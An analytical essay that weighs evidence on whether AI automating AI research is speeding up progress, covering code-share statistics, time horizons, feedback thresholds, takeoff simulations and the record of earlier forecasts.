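In May 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. That figure, from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, counts only lines that went into the company's working software. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included. The typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

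In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed a more direct measure, the share of AI research and development that AI itself performs. Chan and colleagues use this measure when they report the rise from 1% in March to 26% in August. It counts only work that Claude completes with high-level supervision, or "leads", as Campbell (2026) puts it in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. If an engineer gives Claude detailed instructions and keeps correcting it, the work counts towards the share of code that Claude writes, but not towards the 26%.

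Even this share can rise without the most important research getting faster. Suppose a team completes 100 tasks a month, and Claude then takes on 35 extra tasks that nobody had time for. Claude now leads 26% of the work, but the original 100 tasks take as long as before. Anthropic reports that Claude does such extra work. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes to reduce one kind of error, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years.

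OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, AI agents in the company's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, up from less than one before June. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay. But an agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless approach adds as much to the running time as one that spends eight hours solving the problem. Spending can also rise just because a new model costs more. It roughly quadrupled within weeks from late July, when the software developer Simon Willison (2026) guesses staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

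### Running experiments and choosing them

Anthropic's tests suggest that Claude is much better at carrying out research than at deciding what to research. In one test, Claude has to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The comparison with people is striking, but the 52-fold figure is a poor guide to real training runs because the starting code left a lot of room for improvement.

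Anthropic also tested models' judgement by asking what they would have done next at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. But when Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a good choice, the models' suggestions were preferred only about 20% of the time. So Claude could often improve on a researcher's mistakes, but following its advice at every step might have made the research worse.

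OpenAI's data show a similar gap. The company announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning was still a tiny part of the agents' work.

### From more code to faster progress

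An eightfold increase in code can come with a smaller increase in research, because coding is only part of the job and people use more code when writing it takes less work. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimates that coding agents alone had made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. Kwa (2026) assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, so the estimate would be too high if AI writes longer code for the same job. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

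In March 2026, Anthropic also asked 130 research staff how their output with Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though the company expects the true figure was somewhat lower. People find such comparisons hard to make. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

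Suppose the fourfold figure is right. Progress in AI as a whole would still speed up by less, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has used a model in which

speed of software progress = labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

If labour becomes four times as productive and computing stays the same, software progress becomes about 2.1 times as fast. But AI progress also comes from larger training runs and more data. *My picture of the present in AI* puts software's share at perhaps 60% to 80%. If the share is 70% and the other sources keep growing at their old pace, overall AI progress becomes about 1.8 times as fast.

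Greenblatt and Anthropic disagree about this conversion. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the fourfold productivity gain it had observed. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt replies that researchers working about five times as fast would be enough. The calculation above supports his estimate, since a fivefold gain in labour gives an overall speed-up of 2.0, and a fortyfold gain gives 5.6. He thinks a true fourfold gain would already have made AI progress much faster, which is one reason he doubts the survey.

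### A threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

Even a large speed-up may not be self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues test for this by asking how much faster discoveries arrive when software quality rises by 1% while human labour and computing power stay fixed. If discoveries arrive more than 1% faster, progress accelerates.

They get the total by multiplying the effects along each feedback loop and then adding the loops together. For example, suppose a 1% gain in software quality makes AI 2% more capable, and a 1% gain in capability speeds up discovery by 0.3%. This loop contributes 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. Suppose the knowledge behind the better software also helps researchers directly, which adds 0.3. The total is 0.9, so growth slows. If AI became more useful in research, so that a 1% gain in capability sped up discovery by 0.4%, the first loop would contribute 0.8. The total would then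 be 1.1, and growth would accelerate.

Their rough calculation with real data uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests of AI models into one score:

1. Software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1.
2. Each doubling of software efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points.
3. With r at 1, efficiency keeps improving at the same percentage rate only if research effort doubles whenever efficiency does. So 4.5 points must be enough to double research effort, which works out at about 15% per point.
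4. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. If research became four times as productive over that period, as the staff survey suggests, the gain was about 9% per point.

Dividing 9% by 15% gives a feedback strength of about 0.6, well below the threshold of 1. It would have reached 1 only if those 16 points had made research almost 12 times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

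But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and the effect is probably growing. If the first eight points had made no difference and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent figure would be about 17% per point, which is above the threshold. In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say the effect of more capable AI on the pace of research is the most uncertain part.

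### How fast software is improving

The result also depends heavily on the first step. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that training becomes three times as efficient each year, which covers only pre-training. They also list estimates of 3.5-fold and tenfold a year, which include later stages of training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho, Denain and colleagues, estimates about sixfold a year, close to the doubling every 4.5 months that Chan and colleagues use.

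The table repeats the calculation for three of these rates, leaving everything else unchanged.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Research gain needed per ECI point | Feedback strength if the actual gain is 9% |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 15% | 0.6 |
| 6-fold | 9% | 0.9 |
| 10-fold | 7% | 1.2 |

So the conclusion that the feedback is too weak holds comfortably at the lowest rate and barely at the middle one, but fails at the highest. An error in the estimated growth of research effort could push the result the other way. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort was really growing fivefold a year while efficiency tripled, the threshold would be about 23% per point.

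Researchers can't observe software efficiency directly, so they usually measure how much AI has improved and subtract the part that extra training computation would explain. If they overestimate the computation, their estimate of software progress will be too low. Kaplan writes that outsiders have typically overestimated the computation used by Anthropic, which trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He concludes that algorithmic progress has contributed more than computing power to the recent growth in capabilities. He still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because finding better algorithms takes experiments.

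Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish data that would settle much of this. The data include how much computation it took to train each model since 2024, and how research spending divides between staff, data, experiments and running AI agents. There is almost no public information on how much companies spend running agents. Cunningham and colleagues also ask for direct evidence of what AI contributes, such as the share of technical advances that came from AI, or a randomised trial of how much more researchers achieve with a more capable model.

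### Time horizons

METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a 12-hour horizon may finish a task of that length in minutes.

| Estimated doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|
| 7 months (METR's original estimate) | 3.3-fold |
| 4 months (Anthropic) | 8-fold |
| 3.5 months (*METR Time Horizons*, for recent models) | 11-fold |
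| 3 months (Chan and colleagues, since 2024) | 16-fold |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different periods and models. *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR had suspected a faster trend since 2024, but at first had only six data points. Anthropic's own examples show how much the choice of models matters. Its best models went from tasks of four minutes in March 2024 to an hour and a half a year later and 12 hours a year after that. The horizon doubled about every 3.2 months over both years, but every 2.7 months in the first year and every four months in the second, so on these three models alone, progress slowed.

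METR found that Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, which is near the longest it could measure without new tasks. Longer tasks are expensive to create and test because each takes a skilled person days or weeks.

Time horizons could become infinite without anything like infinite intelligence. Suppose a model has a constant chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of work. If that chance is 10%, its time horizon is about seven hours, and if it is 1%, about 69 hours. If the model learns to notice and repair its mistakes, long tasks may stop being riskier than short ones. A model that succeeded at 60% of tasks of every length would still fail 40% of the time, but it would have an infinite time horizon because its success rate would never fall to half.

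A time horizon that grows super-exponentially doesn't show that an intelligence explosion has begun. The measure uses tasks that people can do, so even a perfect score would show only that a model can complete human projects of any length. That would matter a great deal for automating research, but it wouldn't show how far AI could exceed human ability.

### Is AI causing the acceleration?

AI progress has sped up before, when AI could do very little research, so a speed-up can come from a good human idea. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizon began to grow 40% faster that October. Both changes came before Anthropic released its coding agent in February 2025 and roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities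 Accelerated?* (2026) also found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to these models.

The best attempt so far to separate the causes is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, a small team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data, including test results for unreleased models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. That earlier period already includes the reasoning models, so they can't easily explain the whole increase.

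METR tentatively estimates that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping its competitors.

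The public evidence is weaker. The speed-up on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index is 1.9 times, but it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two possible explanations: the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or its models may be less specialised for benchmarks than its competitors'. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone could also fit a single jump by Mythos in an otherwise steady trend, but the unreleased models make that much harder to believe.

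Karthik Tadepalli accepts that progress has sped up but doubts the 80% figure. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), he argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments. Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling both labour and research computing makes software progress twice as fast, while doubling labour alone makes it only 46% faster. When Tadepalli counts the extra computing separately, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

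Whether to count the acceleration from added computers separately depends on the question. If Anthropic bought the computers because AI was useful, then AI indirectly caused that part of the acceleration too. But a software intelligence explosion has to happen with a fixed stock of hardware, so the smaller share, which excludes the added computers, is the better guide to whether one is possible.

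The size of the speed-up also doesn't show how strong the feedback is. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI development as a series of cycles and examines whether a small improvement in one cycle leads to larger or smaller improvements in later ones. In its model, progress can be fast even when the feedback is very weak, for example if a company doubles its pace by buying computers. Improvements can also start to amplify each other before any acceleration is visible, so a company might have just crossed that threshold while still progressing at its old pace.

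### What today's measurements can't show

Even a perfect measurement of the feedback in 2026 would describe only AI systems at their current level. Ord argues that such measurements can neither confirm nor rule out an intelligence explosion, because the outcome depends on how the feedback changes as AI improves.

The feedback could strengthen quickly as AI takes over more research. Suppose AI does its share of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed. If AI's share is 26%, research goes 1.35 times as fast as it would without AI. At 52% it goes 2.1 times as fast, and at 78% it goes 4.5 times as fast. Each step automates the same amount of work, but the first speeds up research by only 35%, while the last more than doubles its speed. A laboratory that extrapolated from the first step would badly underestimate the effect of the last.

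The feedback could also weaken. Anthropic has already found that its staff can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. If reviewing code and waiting for experiments together took up a fifth of the original research time, and AI couldn't shorten either, research could never go more than five times as fast. In that case, the third step would bring research close to that limit, and further automation would speed it up little. Measurements taken after the first step would look the same in both cases.

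## How long a fast period would last and what it would change

Forecasters use simulations because measurements from 2026 can't show how the feedback will change. The results depend heavily on the ranges they choose for unknown quantities, such as how much full automation would initially speed up research.

### Several years of progress in one

Forethought's simulation, by Davidson and Houlden, begins when an AI company fully automates its research. The company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much research labour. Its stock of computers stays the same.

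The first input is how much faster software progress becomes at that moment. Forethought uses a range of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. It bases this partly on a survey of five AI researchers, who guessed that so much extra labour would make AI progress as a whole about five times as fast. Forethought assumes that software has recently contributed half of AI progress, so software alone would have to improve ten times as fast to produce that overall speed-up. When the researchers instead estimated each source of the speed-up separately, such as having fewer bugs or running smaller experiments, their answers implied a 28-fold speed-up in software, nearly three times as much.

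The second input is r, which ranges from 0.4 to 3.6 and falls as software approaches its ceiling. The third is the distance to that ceiling, which Forethought puts at 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent pace. If progress stayed at the median initial speed, four times the recent overall pace, software would reach its ceiling in 1.5 to 4 years.

Forethought estimates about a 60% chance of at least three years of AI progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of at least ten. For comparison, it took three years to get from GPT-2, which could barely write coherently, to ChatGPT.

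Much of this result comes from the first input. Three years of overall progress from software alone equals six years of software progress, so fitting it into one year requires software to improve six times as fast as before. In Forethought's range, there is a 60% chance that the initial speed-up is at least that large. The table compares the simulation with a simpler calculation that has no ceiling and keeps the pace constant after the initial jump.

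| Progress at the recent pace | Simulation | Constant pace after the jump |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years in one year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years in one year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years in four months | about 40% | 21% |
| At least 10 years in four months | about 10% | 0% |

The feedback loop barely changes the chances for a full year, presumably because runs in which progress slows down cancel out those in which it accelerates, but it greatly changes the chances of a shorter and more extreme burst. So someone who doubts that progress would keep accelerating could still accept the 60%, but they would have to accept the guess about the initial speed-up, which comes from small surveys and rough calculations.

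The simulation leaves out growth in computing power, which would speed progress up, and pauses for safety checks or legal review, which would slow it down. Forethought calls the model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and has little confidence in the specific numbers.

### From superhuman coders to superintelligence

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) used a different method in *Takeoff Forecast*, which they wrote for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI progress up to the end of 2027. The forecast assumes that a company builds a "superhuman coder" in March 2027, meaning an AI system that can do the job of the best human coder, but faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies. For each later milestone, they guessed how long human researchers would need to reach it without AI, and then how much AI would speed them up.

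| Milestone | Median date | Time humans alone would need to reach the next one | Speed of software progress compared with humans alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 4 years | 5 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | 19 years | 25 times |
| AI vastly better than any human at AI research | November 2027 | 95 years | 250 times |
| AI vastly better than any human at every mental task | April 2028 | – | 2,000 times |

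Nineteen years of human research would take about nine months at 25 times human speed and about four weeks at 250 times. The speed rises during the step, which lasts four months based on the median dates. In all, about 118 years of human research fit into 13 months.

The speed-ups are smaller than the AI systems' abilities might suggest. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that superhuman coders would make coding about 100 times as fast but research only five times as fast, because people would still have to choose experiments and wait for the results.

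The guesses about human research time are extremely uncertain. The 80% interval for the 95-year step is 2.4 years to a million years, and the interval for the final milestone runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100. Although the median is about one year, there is therefore a substantial chance that the process stalls for decades.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced this forecast with one that treats coding and "research taste" separately. Research taste is the skill of choosing good research directions and experiments, and learning from the results. Once AI does all the coding, further improvements in coding help less and less, because the company doesn't have enough computing power to run every experiment. After that, whether progress keeps accelerating depends mainly on whether the AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find.

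With the model's median values, if research taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of the research speed-up would take 20% longer than the one before. In the *AI 2027* forecast, each took about 30% less time. The result changed mainly because the AI Futures Project lowered its estimate of how quickly AI improves at research taste. It based the new estimate on how quickly AI has gone from matching poor human performers to matching excellent ones on other measures. Even so, the doublings get shorter in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they shorten at least as quickly as in *AI 2027*.

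| | Forethought | *AI 2027* forecast | AI Futures Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | AI does all AI research | AI does all the coding | AI does all the coding |
| Computing power | Fixed | Fixed for training | Keeps growing |
| Main evidence on later progress | Past gains in software efficiency | Guesses about human research time | Past gains in AI skills |
| Central case | Accelerates at first | Accelerates | Slows, if only research taste improves |

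In the AI Futures Model, a weak feedback loop delays superintelligence but seldom prevents it, because computing power keeps growing. With values chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, the chance of getting from fully automated coding to superintelligence is 26% within a year and 43% within three years. Lifland raises these to 30% and 60% in his own forecast, partly because AI could also speed up the design and production of hardware. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added the time needed for training runs to the model, which made very fast outcomes less likely.

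### A coherent pathway

Chan and colleagues sort the obstacles to a software intelligence explosion into four groups and assess the evidence on each.

| Obstacle | Their assessment |
|---|---|
| Improvements get harder to find | Would probably not prevent an explosion, but the data are limited |
| Too little computing power or data | Mixed evidence on computing power; the data shortage varies by field |
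| Some tasks are hard to automate | Need not prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly enough |
| Some steps take a fixed time | No direct evidence |

They conclude that a "coherent pathway" to an explosion fits the existing evidence, so one could happen, but they don't say how likely it is. Four obstacles that each seem surmountable can still be hard to overcome together. If there were an independent 80% chance of overcoming each one, the chance of overcoming all four would be only 41%.

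One argument for a large speed-up is that progress would probably slow dramatically if AI companies had a tenth as many researchers, which suggests that adding researchers would speed it up dramatically. But the effects need not be symmetrical. If labour and computing power have equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, cutting the number of researchers to a tenth would slow progress to 18% of its present speed, while having ten times as many would make it only 1.8 times as fast.

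The 22 authors are an unusually broad group. They include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, three of the most influential researchers in machine learning, as well as the philosopher Hilary Greaves and the economist Anton Korinek. Jakub Pachocki works at OpenAI, Jack Clark at Anthropic and Eric Horvitz at Microsoft. Their agreement shows that the idea has spread well beyond the small group that used to discuss it. But it doesn't independently confirm the estimates, because Davidson and Eth, who produced some of them, are also authors. Several of the others work for companies that would benefit if investors expected very rapid progress.

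### How it could fizzle out

Some sceptics object to how people talk about AI in general. Karpf (2026), in *A few notes on the state of AI right now*, accepts that AI is a real technology but calls the promised AI future "vaporware", a product that companies advertise but never deliver. He complains that "AI" now covers ordinary machine learning, the most advanced systems and things that don't exist yet, which lets the industry use the success of the first two to sell the third. This is a good reason to check what a forecast is about, but it doesn't show that any particular step in the argument for an intelligence explosion fails.

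According to Forethought, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software intelligence explosion would improve algorithms more than tenfold. At the ordinary pace of one doubling every 4.5 months, a tenfold improvement takes only about 15 months. If they are right, next year's AI systems would arrive early, but further progress would have to wait for more computers.

The strongest case for a modest speed-up is that a shortage of computing power for experiments keeps the initial speed-up small, and the difficulty of finding further improvements then grows faster than the AI researchers' ability. Suppose full automation makes software progress three times as fast, so that the first doubling takes 1.5 months instead of 4.5, and each later doubling takes 20% longer than the last. After six doublings, progress is back to its original pace. Those doublings take 15 months instead of 27, which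 brings AI progress forward by about a year.

This case depends on the initial speed-up being small, as well as on progress slowing afterwards. If progress became eight times as fast and then slowed at the same rate, the first 11 doublings would take about a year and a half, compared with about four years at the old pace. Many people would still call that an intelligence explosion, even though progress would slow from the first day.

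No public evidence rules out the modest version. The sixfold ceiling that Epoch AI's elasticity implies would allow an initial threefold speed-up, and the AI Futures Model's central case has a similar slowdown. But a sceptic has to defend both assumptions, since either one alone still allows several years of software progress in a year or two.

### A century in a decade

Faster AI research would matter most if it also sped up the rest of science and technology. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that AI that could replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

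Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The number of AI systems of a given ability that companies could run has been growing about 25-fold a year, because each year such a system needs about a tenth as much computation and companies have about 2.5 times as much computing power. The argument is that once AI does as much research as all humans together, total research effort would grow far faster than it does now.

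A rough calculation suggests that AI could supply enough research effort to fit a century of technological progress into a decade. Suppose discoveries get harder over time, so research effort must grow 4% a year to keep technology advancing at a steady pace. Over a century, the effort needed grows about 50-fold. With a lambda of 0.75, making the same discoveries ten times as fast takes about 22 times as much effort at every stage, or about 1,100 times today's effort by the end. If AI research effort matched human effort today and kept growing 25-fold a year, it would reach that level in a little over two years. At fivefold a year, it would take less than four and a half years.

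So the argument can hold even if AI research stops accelerating or soon slows from its recent pace, but only if a shortage of research labour is the main thing holding technology back. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a greater speed-up in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, where researchers can do most of the work by reasoning or simulation, than in drug development and particle physics, where experiments are slow or expensive.

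To illustrate the effect on society, they imagine that technology had advanced at its normal pace over the last hundred years, but everyone had been awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. People would have had a tenth of the time to think about how to deal with nuclear weapons, antibiotics and the internet. AI advisers could help, but elections, court cases and negotiations would still depend on people who think at the usual speed.

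### What fast minds can't hurry

Vaccine development is a useful test because it includes both very fast and very slow steps. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on the design of their COVID-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020. American regulators authorised the vaccine 342 days after the genome's publication.

| Step | Time | What faster thinking could do |
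|---|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine | 2 days | Save up to 2 days |
| Making the first doses and preparing to test them | 9 weeks | Save some planning time |
| Early trials, up to the start of the large one | 19 weeks | Improve the design of the trials |
| Large trial and official review | 21 weeks | Speed up the analysis and paperwork |

If AI had done the first step instantly and halved the second, the vaccine would still have taken about ten months. The volunteers needed two injections four weeks apart, and researchers then had to wait until enough of the 30,000 people in the large trial had caught the disease. A bigger trial would have reached that number of infections sooner, but it would have needed more volunteers, clinics and doses. After authorisation, factories had to make the vaccine and health workers had to inject people one at a time.

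The table starts with the virus's genome, so it understates how useful AI would be. Designing the vaccine took only two days because scientists had already spent years studying related viruses and the messenger RNA it uses. For a disease that scientists understand poorly, faster research could save years before the first trial. Better predictions could also keep useless candidates out of trials. If AI raises the success rate from one candidate in ten to two in ten, the same number of trials would produce twice as many treatments, though none would arrive sooner.

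The time a product takes to test matters even if laboratories can test many at once. Suppose every new drug needs eight years of testing, and laboratories suddenly start testing ten times as many. For the first eight years, patients get only new drugs that entered testing before the change. New drugs then arrive ten times as fast, so the first decade brings 8 + 2 × 10 = 28 years' worth at the old rate. If AI also cut testing to four years from the start, the total would be 4 + 6 × 10 = 64. For software that takes a month to test, the same tenfold increase would bring about 99 years' worth.

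On these assumptions, a century of progress in a decade is plausible for software and mathematics but not for medicine, unless people find much faster ways to test drugs. Accurate simulations of the body might replace some trials, for example, but scientists would first need to check the simulations against experiments.

Other technologies have similar delays. Chan and colleagues point out that even AI systems better than humans at everything might not speed up technology much, because it takes time to run experiments, set up supply chains for specialised materials and comply with regulation. An AI system might design a better battery in an afternoon, but a company would still have to find a mine for an unusual ingredient, build a factory and convince regulators that the battery was safe. Robots could eventually do much of the construction, but enough of them would have to be built first.

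Governments can shorten regulatory delays, unlike the other delays. During the pandemic, regulators began reviewing vaccine data before the trials had finished. But shortening reviews to keep up with AI also leaves governments less time to notice mistakes.

Delays could be dangerous if they slow defence more than attack. Chan and colleagues note that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make and deliver a vaccine. In computer security, attackers and defenders both work mostly with software, so defenders have a better chance of keeping up.

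### How earlier forecasts have fared

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

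| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Todd: best AI score on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Superforecasters: combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| *AI 2027*: annualised revenue of the largest AI company in September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
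| More than 1,000 AI researchers: AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Shorter-range forecasts have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast of the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The forecasters underestimated progress on a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points, but most of their other median forecasts were fairly close.

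These results are evidence against the idea that predictions of rapid AI progress are usually hype, but much weaker evidence for an intelligence explosion. Todd says his early forecasts were too low partly because he thought the faster progress that began in 2024 might not last, but it did. Progress can exceed forecasts without any feedback from AI research if a steady trend continues when forecasters expected it to slow down.

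Revenue is an even less direct guide. A company can earn more because customers find new uses for its models, even if the models' ability to do research improves no faster than before. *AI 2027* greatly underestimated revenue but overestimated the overall pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the quantities they had forecast were changing at about 65% of the predicted pace, and the AI Futures Project later raised this estimate to between 70% and 90%.

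Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that at 65% of the scenario's pace, the period from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, instead of falling within 2027. This assumes that progress would stay at 65% of the scenario's pace after AI took over the research, which nobody can check yet.

Forecasts of when the fast period will start have also changed a great deal. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's new model put the median date for fully automated coding three to five years later than its old one had, mostly because of changes to the model and only partly because of new evidence. One change corrected an assumption that software improvements would not get harder to find. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objects that changing a single uncertain number in the new model could move the date from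 2028 to 2049.

The dates then moved closer again. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that AI able to replace all human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed things down. Their biggest reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which they calculated that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, they had given this less than a 4% chance even in their most aggressive forecast.

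A surprise that large shows that something in the model was wrong, but not how to correct it. The assessment behind the new forecast is also uncertain, since METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees that forecast dates should move earlier but puts the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worries that some people are overreacting.

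Forecasters have a better record on the wider economy. Todd and most others expected AI to have no large effects on economic output or employment by late 2026, and he judges they were right. Over the same 18 months, AI went from struggling with research-level mathematics to solving famous open problems. This fits the view that technology and the economy will change later and more slowly than AI itself. But today's AI systems still can't do most jobs on their own, so it is weak evidence of how long the delay would be once they could.
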